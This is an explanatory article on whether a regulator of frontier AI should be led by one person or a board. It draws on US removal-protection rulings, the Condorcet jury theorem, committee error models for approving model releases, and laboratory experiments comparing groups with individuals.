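# Single-head versus board governance for regulators of advanced AI

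## What separates a single-head regulator from a board-run one?

A regulator is a public body that makes and enforces rules for an industry or activity. The statute that creates a regulator must assign its legal powers, such as granting licences, issuing binding rules or fining companies. In a single-head regulator, one person holds those powers, and their title may be director, administrator or commissioner. In a board-run regulator, a group holds the powers and decides collectively, so no member can exercise them alone. Both forms are common. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) surveyed 81 US federal agencies, including cabinet departments, and found that 38 had a single head and 43 had a board. People who want a dedicated agency for artificial intelligence (AI) have to make the same choice and can draw on a long record from finance, competition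 and data protection.

### The main forms

The simplest kind of regulator has a single director. The best-known example in finance is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that supervises banks and lenders on behalf of their customers. Congress put the bureau under one director, whom the president appoints for five years with the Senate's consent (Shane, *SEILA LAW LCC v. CFPB and the Persistent Myths of Presidentialism*). The director can issue a rule or open a case without a vote.

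In a corporation sole, the office itself is the legal person. Staff act in the officeholder's name, and a company that challenges a fine sues the officeholder. The UK's data protection regulator had this form until 30 September 2026. On that date, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), all the Information Commissioner's functions passed to a new body whose members share responsibility for its decisions.

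A multimember commission is a board-run regulator whose members, usually full-time, vote on rules and cases themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, has had this form since 1914. Its five seats have staggered seven-year terms (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026), and no more than three members may come from one political party.

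Most members of a governing board are part-time. They set strategy and oversee a chief executive who runs the agency day to day. The UK's new Information Commission has this structure. The law firm CMS describes its planned board as a chair, a chief executive and seven non-executive directors, and compares it with two older British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority.

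A single-head regulator differs from a board-run one in whether one person or the members together make the legally binding decisions. An organisation chart is a poor guide to this, because most agencies have both a chief and a board of some kind. Hanretty and Koop (2009), in *Comparing regulatory agencies*, surveyed 175 regulators in 88 countries and found that the typical one had a head and board members, all serving renewable five-year terms. In US commissions the members decide together, and *The Chairman or the Board?* concludes that the constitutional head of each such agency is its board "acting jointly", whatever powers the chair has over staff. Practice can differ greatly from the legal position. Phillips (2024), in *The Inadvertent Creation of Strong-Chair Commissions*, argues that chairs are so rarely outvoted that they are their agencies' principal policymakers.

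### Five features that vary separately

Congress created the first US regulatory commission, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887 to regulate the railways. It had five members on staggered six-year terms, no more than three from one party, and the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Later commissions copied much of this design, and people came to treat "commission" and "independent agency" as near synonyms. The reference article *Commissions, Government* instead defines a commission by its plural leadership, and adds that some autonomy "usually, if not inevitably" comes with it.

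The package contains at least five separate choices, including how many people hold the power and whether they have removal protection, a rule that lets a president or minister dismiss a regulator's leader only for stated causes. A lone director can have this protection just as a commissioner can. In Hanretty and Koop's survey, 52% of the regulators that answered the question allowed their chief executive to be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy, while 30% allowed dismissal for any reason. Another 13% had no rule, and in 5% nobody could dismiss the chief executive.

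Staggered terms and party balance, by contrast, make sense only for a group. Under staggered terms, seats fall vacant in different years, so a new president inherits members whom a predecessor chose. A party-balance rule caps the number of members from one party. Commissions differ in which protections they have. Bednar (2018), in *Statutory Characteristics and Current Configurations of Independent Commissions*, coded the statutes of 24 US commissions and found staggered terms in 17, party limits in 19 and removal protection in 16. All 24 had a party limit or removal protection, but only 11 had both. The Federal Reserve Board, the US central bank's governing body, has removal protection but no party limit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, has a party limit but no removal protection in its statute, although courts have long assumed that its members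 have it. Bednar noted that if a commission has a party limit but no removal protection, a president could dismiss the opposition party's firmest members and replace them with milder people from the same party.

Board members may also be full-time or part-time. Part-time members can do less themselves, since someone who attends a monthly meeting depends heavily on papers that staff prepare. US regulatory commissioners usually work full-time, but the Congressional Research Service (1996) noted exceptions among federal boards, including the Legal Services Corporation and the Postal Service.

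Finally, the people who lead an agency need not be the ones who decide individual cases. FTC commissioners both authorise cases and rule on those that the agency hears in-house. In US workplace safety, the Secretary of Labor, a single head, is responsible for the rules and inspections, but a separate three-member body, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, hears employers' challenges to penalties. Either form of regulator can have a decision panel, a small group that decides cases separately from the investigators.

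Boards differ from one another about as much as they differ from single heads. *Appendix A. Statutory Characteristics of Multi-Member Bodies with Fixed Terms* (2023) scores US boards on six features: protection from removal, staggered terms, party balance, the power to go to court without the Justice Department, funding from fees, and exemption from White House review of rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has all six, while the Railroad Retirement Board has none.

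Datla and Revesz made the most systematic attempt to examine these features separately. They checked the statutes of their 81 agencies for seven signs of independence: removal protection, fixed terms, a multimember structure, party balance, authority over litigation, authority over budgets and communication with Congress, and authority to decide cases. No feature appeared in every agency that lawyers commonly call independent. Removal protection was present in some multimember agencies and some single-head agencies, and absent in others of each kind.

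| | One person at the top | A group at the top |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal protection in the statute** | 4 agencies, e.g. CFPB, Social Security Administration | 19 agencies, e.g. FTC, Federal Reserve |
| **No removal protection in the statute** | 34 agencies, e.g. Environmental Protection Agency, NASA | 24 agencies, e.g. SEC, Federal Communications Commission |

*Counts from the lists in Datla and Revesz, as the law stood when they wrote.*

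Boards had written protection against dismissal more often than single heads did (about 44% against 11%), though most boards had none. Comparing the average board with the average single head therefore partly compares protected leaders with unprotected ones, and may attribute to the number of leaders an effect that comes from the dismissal rule. Datla and Revesz counted only explicit clauses, so they classed the SEC as unprotected, but they add that reclassifying such agencies as protected would not change their conclusion. They would place every agency on a spectrum instead of labeling it "independent" or "executive".

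Court rulings have since moved several agencies between the rows of this table by ending their leaders' protection from removal, but none between its columns, because the number of leaders hasn't changed. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the CFPB director's protection in *Seila Law*. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts that the bureau's single-director design was central to that ruling. The Court still treated some multimember agencies as different then, but on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it struck down the protection of FTC commissioners too. The FTC still has five seats. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of other commissions at will. The Federal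 Reserve is the main exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. A legislature can decide how many people lead an agency separately from how well they are protected from removal.

### Four tests of a good structure

Independence, resistance to capture, speed and technical competence matter most in judging the two forms, though each is easier to define than to measure.

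Independence is a regulator's ability to reach its own decisions without direction from politicians. Researchers usually measure formal independence, the kind written in law, by coding statutes. Selin (2018) did this for US agencies, relying mainly on statutory text to apply the same standard to each, and Hanretty and Koop asked regulators about their rules on appointment, dismissal, budgets and instructions from ministers. Such scores are comparable across many agencies, but they can miss what happens in practice. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, reviewed the research and found that the surrounding politics (including how many other actors can block a decision) and how easily staff can leave for other jobs may matter at least as much as the formal rules. Better evidence of independence in practice is how often politicians dismiss a regulator's leaders early and whether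 its decisions shift when the government changes.

A regulator is captured when it systematically favours the industry it regulates over the public it serves. A regulator independent of politicians can still be captured, and Carrigan and Poole list capture among the possible drawbacks of independence, alongside weaker public accountability. Possible measures of capture include the share of leaders who come from the industry or leave for it, the record of whom officials meet, and the changes that companies obtain between a draft rule and the final one. None is conclusive, because a rule that pleases an industry may also be the right rule. The best evidence comes from comparing a regulator's decisions with some outside standard of what the public interest required.

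Speed looks like the easiest of the four tests to measure, because one can count the days between a complaint, an application or an accident and the regulator's decision. The count has to include time when the regulator could not act. A board cannot make a valid decision without a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, and Bednar recorded whether each of his 24 commissions had lacked one for more than 30 days since 2000. A single-head regulator has an equivalent problem when its top post is empty and nobody has clear authority to stand in. A fast decision is of little use if it is wrong, so it makes sense to consider speed together with the last test.

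Technical competence is the ability to understand the evidence in a field and decide correctly on it. Credentials are a crude measure of this ability. Fifteen of Bednar's commissions had to have members with some expertise, but the requirements ranged from a detailed list for the board that investigates chemical accidents (accident reconstruction, toxicology and so on) to merely requiring that members of a mine safety commission be "qualified". Credentials are only an input, so evidence about results has to come from how often courts overturn an agency's findings, how its forecasts turn out and whether outside experts agree with its assessments. It also matters whose competence is measured, because a leader with no technical training may have an excellent staff and listen to it.

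### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing the average scores of single-head and board-run regulators on these measures would not isolate the effect of structure, because legislatures choose a structure for reasons that also affect how the agency later performs. Statisticians call this a selection problem.

According to Datla and Revesz, Congress had the early regulatory commissions act by deciding cases, partly to appease judges who distrusted regulations and might more readily accept rulings from a body that resembled a court. Multimember structures thus went to agencies with court-like work. If such an agency is slower than a single-head one, the cause may be its hearings rather than the number of people who vote. Datla and Revesz also cite research by the political scientist David Lewis, who found that Congress adds insulating features and party-balance rules more often when different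 parties control the presidency and Congress. An agency created under divided government may start with a vaguer mandate and more enemies than one designed by a united government.

In the fight over the CFPB, people chose a structure for its expected effect on policy. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Single director not commission should head consumer financial agency* (June 2010) argued for one strong director instead of a five-member commission, to keep the agency free of industry influence and "costly delays". In December 2011 Senate Republicans blocked the president's nominee for director, demanding a board among other changes. They said a board would make the rules more balanced and stable. Datla and Revesz suspected that Republicans also wanted a board because they disliked the coming rules, which a board might issue later or fail to agree on. Both camps seem to have expected a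 single director to regulate faster. If supporters of strict regulation tend to win single directors and its opponents tend to win boards, single-head agencies will look more vigorous even where the structure has no effect.

The number of commissions is weak evidence in their favour for a similar reason. Credit Slips' *CFPB Commission Structure Proposals* (2016) argues that belief in their better governance played no part in making them common in the US, and that Congress hardly ever debated the choice. Carrigan and Poole argue more broadly that agency design often comes out of a political process whose participants may care little how the resulting policy works in practice.

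Comparisons that hold more things constant deserve more weight. One kind compares a regulator before and after it changes form but keeps its duties, as the UK's data protection regulator did in September 2026, although governments have reasons for such changes too. Another compares members of one agency before and after a court changes the rule on dismissing them, while the number of seats stays the same. The *Slaughter* ruling has created many cases of the second kind, but they are only months old. Controlled experiments on how groups and individuals decide avoid the selection problem altogether, but their conditions differ more from those in real agencies.

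### What a regulator of frontier AI would have to decide

How much each test counts depends on the decisions an agency has to make, and a regulator of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would face several kinds. It might have to order an emergency restriction within hours or days when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. It might have to approve or refuse the release of a new model, based on test results that few people outside the developers can interpret. It would write standards for testing, security and incident reporting, which bind every developer and which companies need to be able to plan around. It would also set penalties for those who break the rules, and an accused company can fairly ask to be judged by someone other than its investigator. Speed is especially important for emergency restrictions, and technical competence for release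 decisions. Standards and penalties give companies the most reason to lobby and politicians the most reason to interfere.

Nobody has settled which form suits that mixture. In February 2026 George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator brought together many of the people who have proposed a new US agency for AI and digital technology. The organisers had found more than 20 works, including papers, books and bills, that propose such an agency or analyse the idea. On 31 March Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) published the remaining open questions in *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*. Their list begins with the benefits and drawbacks of a commission compared with a single director, ahead of how to avoid capture, whether the agency should license companies, and which enforcement tools work fastest.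 They asked this first question with the pending challenges to removal protection in mind. Three months later *Slaughter* largely settled the removal issue for US commissions that enforce the law against private companies, but left open how many people should be in charge.

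## Do boards make more accurate and better informed decisions?

The usual argument for boards is that several people make fewer mistakes than one. Alice Lesniak set out the reasoning in a memo for the Constitutional Accountability Center, a US legal advocacy group: board members have to debate and reconcile different arguments, so their decisions should be more moderate and better informed. Part of this argument is mathematical, and economists have tested part of it in laboratories, but there is less evidence from working agencies.

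### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote reaches the right answer. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number n of people who vote on it. Each has the same probability p of voting correctly. They also vote independently, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

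P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly j people vote correctly, and the sum covers every j that is a majority. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if p is above one half, a group of three or more is more accurate than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If p is below one half, the group is less accurate than one member, and adding people lowers its accuracy further.

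If each member of a five-person board is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 83.7% of the time. A single expert who is right 85% of the time would be more accurate than this board, but less accurate than a board of seven such members, whose majority would be right 87.4% of the time. On a question that misleads most people, so that each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a five-person board would be right only 31.7% of the time.

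Real boards are unlikely to vote independently. Their members read the same staff papers, hear from the same companies and may have trained in the same profession. If all five members share one judgement on half the questions, they are right on 70% of those, as a single member would be. On the other half they still reach 83.7%, so their overall accuracy falls to 76.8%, and the board loses half its advantage over a single member. Adding members would not solve the problem, because even a board of thousands would still be wrong on 30% of the questions where everyone thinks alike, and so could not exceed 85% overall.

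A board therefore benefits from having more members only to the extent that they think differently. US federal appeals courts, where judges sit in panels of three, offer some evidence. Panels that mix the two parties' appointees have written less polarised opinions than panels from one party. Some of the moderation attributed to commissions may thus come from party-balance rules rather than the number of seats.

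The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer. One such question, at least in principle, is whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen. How much risk the public should accept in return for the model's benefits is a question about values. A board can represent more views on it than one person can, but no formula shows that the board's vote is more accurate.

### Two ways to be wrong

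A regulator deciding whether a developer may release an AI model can make two kinds of mistake. It can refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Condorcet's formula treats these mistakes as one, but *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses them separately. Its model was meant for firms choosing between investment projects, but it also fits the regulator's decision.

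In one model, a committee of n members approves a project if at least k of them vote for it. Each member is more likely to vote for a good project than a bad one. The chance that the committee approves a project is the same sum as Condorcet's, except that it starts at k votes instead of a bare majority. Raising k makes approval harder, so the committee approves fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

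With three reviewers who each misjudge 20% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, the choice of rule has a large effect:

| Rule for approving a model | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 20% |
| Two of three have to approve | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three have to approve | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Any one approval is enough | 48.8% | 0.8% |

If three reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of misjudging a model, deciding by majority roughly halves both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections compared with a single reviewer. Requiring unanimous approval almost eliminates wrongful approvals, since all three reviewers would have to make the same mistake (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%), but it blocks nearly half of the safe models.

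Sah and Stiglitz showed that the best voting rule depends on the quality of the projects submitted and the harm from each kind of error. They combined these into one number, β, which is the share of bad projects times the loss from approving one, divided by the share of good projects times the gain from approving one. When β is 1 and the two errors are equally likely, majority rule is best. As β rises, the committee should require wider agreement. In the three-reviewer example, majority rule is best when β is between a quarter and four, and unanimity is best above four. If half of all submitted models were dangerous, unanimity would be best once the harm from releasing a dangerous model exceeded four times the benefit of releasing a safe one. If only one model in a hundred were dangerous, the harm would have to be about 400 times the benefit. A regulator worried about mass casualties might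 well judge the harm to be that large, but one concerned with faulty customer-service bots would not.

This analysis supports having several reviewers, but they need not all sit at the top of the agency. Sah and Stiglitz also modelled a hierarchy in which each level reviews only what the level below has approved. A project then needs everyone's approval, as in a committee that requires unanimity. A single-head agency in which an evaluator, a division chief and the director must each approve a model would therefore have the same error rates as a unanimous committee of three, approving 0.8% of dangerous models and refusing 48.8% of safe ones. It would also need fewer reviews, because review stops at the first refusal. The committee reviews every model three times, whereas the hierarchy would review a dangerous model 1.24 times on average and a safe one 2.44 times.

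The equivalence holds only if the director judges the evidence afresh instead of trusting the division chief. A committee is also more flexible, since it can require any level of agreement, while a strict hierarchy always requires unanimity. For both forms, the model assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and differs only in judgement, but commissioners from rival parties may want different outcomes.

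### Experiments with groups and individuals

Alan Blinder served as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the 1990s and left believing that committees were slow to change course. He and the economist John Morgan then compared groups with individuals in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan 2000). The same students, mostly Princeton undergraduates, made decisions both alone and in groups of five, so differences in ability between students could not explain the results.

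In the first experiment, a computer simulated an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At a random point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour and 30% of the other. Players drew balls for as long as they liked and then guessed which colour had become more common. They started each round with 40 points, gained 60 for a correct guess and lost one for each draw between the change and their guess, whether they guessed too early or too late. Over 20 sessions, groups scored 86.8 on average and individuals 83.7. Groups guessed the right colour 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%. This gap narrowed from 5 percentage points to 2.9 when Blinder and Morgan left out the early rounds, in which people were still learning the game.

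The second experiment resembled a central bank's work. Students who had taken a course in macroeconomics set interest rates in a simulated economy for 20 quarters, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. At an unannounced time, a lasting change in demand hit the economy, and the players had to spot it among smaller random disturbances. Groups scored 88.3 and individuals 85.3. Groups made their first interest rate change in the right direction 90.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals. Groups did not need significantly more data than individuals before they acted in either experiment. Blinder and Morgan did not time the discussions, but they were sure that groups took longer by the clock.

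These gains are much smaller than the jury theorem would predict. If five independent people were each right 84.3% of the time, their majority would be right 97.0% of the time, well above what the groups achieved. One likely reason is that everyone in a group saw the same balls or the same economic figures, so an unlucky run could mislead all five at once. Players also influenced each other, and once three or four agreed, the others nearly always agreed too, immediately. Half of the group rounds required a majority and half required unanimity, but this made no significant difference to the quality of decisions in either game. The large differences between voting rules in Sah and Stiglitz's model depend on members keeping to their own judgement.

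In *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005), Bank of England economists Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot repeated the interest-rate game with a larger sample of 170 London School of Economics students, divided into 34 committees of five. Each student played four rounds alone, eight in a committee and four more alone. In the committee rounds, each member entered a preferred interest rate and the computer applied the middle one. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41, while a near-optimal rule based on full knowledge of the simulated economy scored 85.

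Inexperience explains some of that gap, since individuals' average score had risen to 51 by their last four rounds. Committees also limited the damage from very poor players, whose votes rarely decided the middle rate. But committees still scored 12.9 points more than their middle-ranked member did alone in the final rounds. Lombardelli and colleagues attributed the rest of the gap to members learning from each other's votes.

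However, committees did not beat their best member by the standard of those final rounds. Lombardelli and colleagues argued that a committee is still the safer choice because it is hard to know in advance who will perform best. This argument applies fairly well to regulators. A government that could reliably identify the best candidate would lose little by appointing that person alone, but one that often chooses badly, or chooses for loyalty, has more to gain from a group that can outvote its weakest members, provided it doesn't choose the whole group that way.

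The London experiment also tested whether deliberation helps, which is central to the usual case for boards. Committees whose members could talk scored 67, and those whose members could only see each other's votes scored 69, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit of committees seems to have come from combining and observing several judgements. Lombardelli and colleagues expected discussion to matter more in real policymaking, where the problems are more complex, but their data don't support this.

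*Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) reports a later experiment on group size and leadership, in which 252 Berkeley students played the interest-rate game alone and in groups of four or eight. Groups again did better than individuals, by 86.6 points to 81.1. After adjustment for players' ability, groups of eight beat groups of four by only 1.3 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Half of the groups were led by the member who had scored highest when playing alone. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double. Groups with leaders did no better than groups without them. These leaders had less power than a strong agency chair, who also controls staff and the agenda, so the result is weak evidence of how a commission performs under one.

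The experiments isolate the effect of having several decision-makers better than any comparison of agencies could, but under unusually favourable conditions. Players faced the same task dozens of times and saw a score within minutes, whereas a regulator of frontier AI would see few comparable cases and might never learn whether a model it refused was safe. Everyone in a group wanted the same result, and nobody lobbied them. The players also had no staff, and Blinder and Morgan mention that their subjects lacked the forecasts and analysis that central bankers receive. The experiments therefore compare an unaided person with an unaided group, while the head of a regulator may have hundreds of specialists to consult.

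Other research is less favourable to groups. Team-managed mutual funds have done no better than funds with one manager, and sometimes worse. Psychological experiments reviewed by Lombardelli and colleagues found that discussion can push a group further in the direction its majority already favoured. One study of US foreign policy found that cohesive groups with a strong leader sometimes made decisions that most members disagreed with, especially when short of time. An emergency could create the same conditions at an AI regulator.

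### Evidence from working agencies

The best-known study of panels in a real agency concerns social security appeals. When the US government denies a claim for benefits, the claimant can appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the agency. Jerry Mashaw and colleagues compared single judges with panels in *Social Security Hearings and Appeals* (1978). According to Lesniak's summary, panels decided cases more consistently and moderated the most extreme decisions.

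Simple arithmetic shows why panels would have this effect. If a lenient judge would grant 90% of appeals and two colleagues would each grant half, a claimant who appears before the lenient judge alone has a 90% chance of success. If all three hear the appeal, judge it independently and decide by majority, the chance is 70%, so the outcome depends less on which judge is assigned.

Consistency is valuable in itself, because people with similar cases deserve similar treatment. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, since a panel can be consistently too strict. The study also concerns the people who decide cases, not those who run the agency. Having a single head, as the Social Security Administration does today, doesn't prevent an agency from using panels. A single-head AI regulator could likewise have several people decide on fines.

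Evidence about agency leadership is harder to interpret. Two presidential advisory bodies, in 1937 and 1971, judged commissions to be poor managers, but neither had much data. *The Purposes and Limits of Independent Agencies* (Verkuil, 1988) attributes the popularity of independent agencies more to rivalry between Congress and the president than to systematic analysis of their effectiveness.

Ratings from the George W. Bush administration allow a direct comparison of commissions with other agencies. Between 2003 and 2008 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, scored federal programmes from 0 to 100. Examiners answered 25 to 30 questions about each programme. Half of the score depended on the programme's results and the rest on its purpose, planning and management. Of 1,016 rated programmes, 75 belonged to commissions and 941 to other agencies, mostly cabinet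 departments. The commissions' programmes averaged 74.4 and the others 66.3. About 49% of the commissions' programmes received the top grade, "Effective", against 17% of the rest.

Some of this gap arises because departments run more grant programmes, which tend to score badly because states or charities deliver the results. Adjusting for the type of programme reduces the commissions' lead to 5.7 points. The lead is concentrated in the section on results, where it is about 9.5 points after further adjustments, including for budget and the agency's political leaning. Programmes under commissions did not score significantly better on purpose, planning or management.

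The ratings also help to separate the effect of having several leaders from the effect of insulating leaders from political control. Among agencies without a commission, programmes scored no higher where the law placed tighter limits on appointing and dismissing leaders. Freedom from White House review of budgets and rules wasn't associated with higher scores either. This suggests that group leadership mattered more than independence. However, most commissions also have staggered terms or party balance, and the data can't separate the effects of those features from the effect of having several members.

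The result is much weaker for regulators, though. The commissions' advantage came from research programmes and from services that federal employees deliver directly, while their 23 regulatory programmes showed no significant advantage or disadvantage. The research result depends heavily on the National Science Foundation, which funds scientists and has a 25-member governing board. Ten of its 11 programmes received the top grade, but its success may have little to do with how many people lead it. Congress may also have given its vaguest and most political programmes to departments, which would lower their scores under any leadership. Finally, the examiners rated how well programmes worked but did not check whether an agency had made the right decision on a drug, a merger or a reactor.

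### Where technical knowledge enters an agency

Counting votes doesn't account for where the voters get their information. A regulator can draw on the expertise of its leaders, outside advisers or staff, and the number of leaders directly affects only the leaders' expertise.

Lesniak argues that commissions bring expertise to an agency's leadership. Presidents tend to choose members with long experience of the relevant industry, and fixed terms give those members time to learn the work and teach newer colleagues. Some statutes also require relevant qualifications, but a legislature can impose the same requirement on a single director and give that director a long term. Unlike a single director, whose departure removes all of the leadership's experience at once, a board with staggered terms retains experienced members when one leaves. It also matters whether members work full-time. Australia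 moved its prudential regulator, which supervises banks and insurers, from a part-time board to full-time members.

The leader's background also seems to affect performance. Carrigan and Poole conclude from their review that agencies under career civil servants tend to perform better than those under political appointees, because career officials know the policy area and the organisation more deeply. Political appointees keep an agency closer to what elected politicians want. In the Bush-era ratings, programmes with career managers scored 7.2 points higher on results than similar programmes under political appointees, not far short of the 9.5-point difference for commissions. Programmes whose managers had worked on the president's campaign did worse than those under other appointees. Most of the programme managers worked below the head of the agency, so the figures do not show what would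 happen if an engineer replaced a politician at the top. But they suggest that choosing one leader well may help about as much as adding more leaders.

The jury theorem can show when a mixed board would decide more accurately than a technically trained head, who seems the obvious choice for a field as difficult as frontier AI. If an expert who is right 85% of the time sits with four members who are each right 70% of the time, and all five vote independently, the majority is right 87.7% of the time, slightly more often than the expert alone. If the four non-experts share one judgement on half the questions and vote independently on the rest, the board's accuracy falls to 78.8%, because they outvote the expert whenever they are wrong together. If they always defer to the expert, the board is exactly as accurate as the expert but the regulator pays four extra salaries. A mixed board therefore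 needs members who know enough to form their own view and know when to defer to the expert.

Breadth of expertise is a better argument for a board. Judging a frontier model may require knowledge of machine learning, cybersecurity, biology and law, and few people are expert in more than one of these. A director who has spent a career training neural networks may judge a biological risk no better than an intelligent outsider. A board can include someone from each field, and Blinder and Morgan suspected that larger groups gain more when their members specialise. Members of the groups they studied did not specialise, which may be one reason why groups of eight did hardly better than groups of four.

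Under either form, staff can supply that breadth, and in greater depth than board members can. A board of five has room for perhaps one biologist, while a well-funded agency can employ a whole team. Skilled staff also don't need a board to have influence. Carrigan and Poole list deeper expertise among the benefits of independence from politicians, since staff have more reason to learn about a policy area when they expect policy to last. A single-head agency can have that independence too.

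Good staff work can even reduce the benefit of having a board. If one evaluation team is right 85% of the time and the agency's leaders always follow its report, the agency is right 85% of the time whether it has one leader or five. To do better, someone has to examine the evidence separately. A single director who commissioned three independent evaluations of a model, each right 85% of the time, and followed the majority would be right 93.9% of the time. For technical questions, then, commissioning separate evaluations probably matters more than adding board members. A director or a board might skip these evaluations to save time, but a statute can require them of either.

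## Does a board protect a US regulator from the president?

An accurate technical judgement does little good if a president can dismiss the people who made it and appoint others to reverse it. From 1935 the Supreme Court let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners, but since the rulings of June 2026 almost nobody who leads a US regulator has had this removal protection. Commissions still have their other features, but Congress designed those to work alongside removal protection.

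### How the Supreme Court ended removal protection

The US Constitution has no rule about dismissing officials. It gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must ensure that the laws are carried out. The courts have therefore had to decide whether Congress can make some officials hard to dismiss. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, although a statute required that consent. The Court also suggested that presidents may dismiss any executive officer they appoint.

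Nine years later the Court took a different view of commissions. President Franklin Roosevelt had asked William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, to resign two years into a seven-year term. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt fired him without citing any of the statute's causes for removal. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for the unpaid salary, and in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the justices unanimously sided with the estate. They reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power, because it assisted Congress by investigating and reporting and the courts by judging cases. The argument depended mainly on the FTC's work and much less on its number of seats. In 1988 the Court even upheld removal protection for a lone official, the independent counsel who investigated crimes by senior members of the government.

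The number of leaders became decisive in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). The Court declared a general rule that presidents can dismiss executive officers at will, with two exceptions, for expert agencies led by a group and for inferior officers, who have limited duties and work under a more senior official. The CFPB's director fitted neither exception. The majority objected that one person could set policy for a large part of the economy without having to persuade colleagues or obey a superior. It struck down the director's protection from dismissal but let the bureau continue, and Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by making the bureau a commission. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the majority's reasoning was backwards, since a president can control one person more easily than a group.

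*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended the rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose single director oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Court rejected the argument that the director could be protected from removal because the agency had narrower powers than the CFPB. President Biden replaced the director, a Trump appointee, on the day of the ruling.

For the next few years, anyone who wanted an independent US regulator had a strong legal reason to choose a commission. President Trump challenged this in 2025 by dismissing dozens of officials who had statutory protection against removal. Members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those dismissed included the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Their dismissal letters cited no misconduct, only that their service was inconsistent with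 the administration's priorities.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal from the FTC by six votes to three. Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that officials who carry out the law are using the president's power, so the president must be able to remove them. He relied on the founders' decision to have a single president, on debates in the first Congress in 1789 and on *Myers*. The FTC writes binding rules, judges companies in its own proceedings and sues them in federal court, and the majority classed all of this as executive power. In *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court had assumed that the FTC had no such power. The majority concluded that almost nothing was left of that precedent and overruled what remained.

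Roberts also doubted that removal protection had ever kept agencies out of politics. He thought commissioners who don't depend on the president come to depend more on Congress. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's argument that shared leadership hides faults because the public cannot tell whom to blame. Hamilton was defending a single president, but his argument applies to any board. The Court did not apply it to boards, and Congress may still create commissions.

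Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution does not address the president's power to remove officials and that Congress had limited presidential control from the start. The Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt, included the chief justice and the vice president, and no president could dismiss either from their main post. Since 1887, more than a dozen presidents had accepted commissions with removal protection. Sotomayor agreed that officials should answer to the president, but she thought continuity and impartiality also mattered, and that Congress and the president should decide how to balance these aims. She added that the protection had been modest, since the FTC's priorities had changed markedly under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. The majority answered that presidents could remove members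 of the early commissions from those roles, and that long practice cannot change the Constitution.

The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denied. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to leave in place an order that keeps her in office while she sues. The majority held that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that courts can review whether the cause is sufficient. It also upheld the rule that a president can remove governors only for cause. The founders had put the First Bank of the United States beyond the president's control, and the majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition.

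The Federal Reserve's board structure therefore didn't protect it, since the FTC has a board too. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted against Slaughter, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may now need a precedent from the founding era to justify their protection. The ruling is also provisional for Cook herself, because the lower courts have yet to examine the allegation and Trump could try again to remove her with proper notice.

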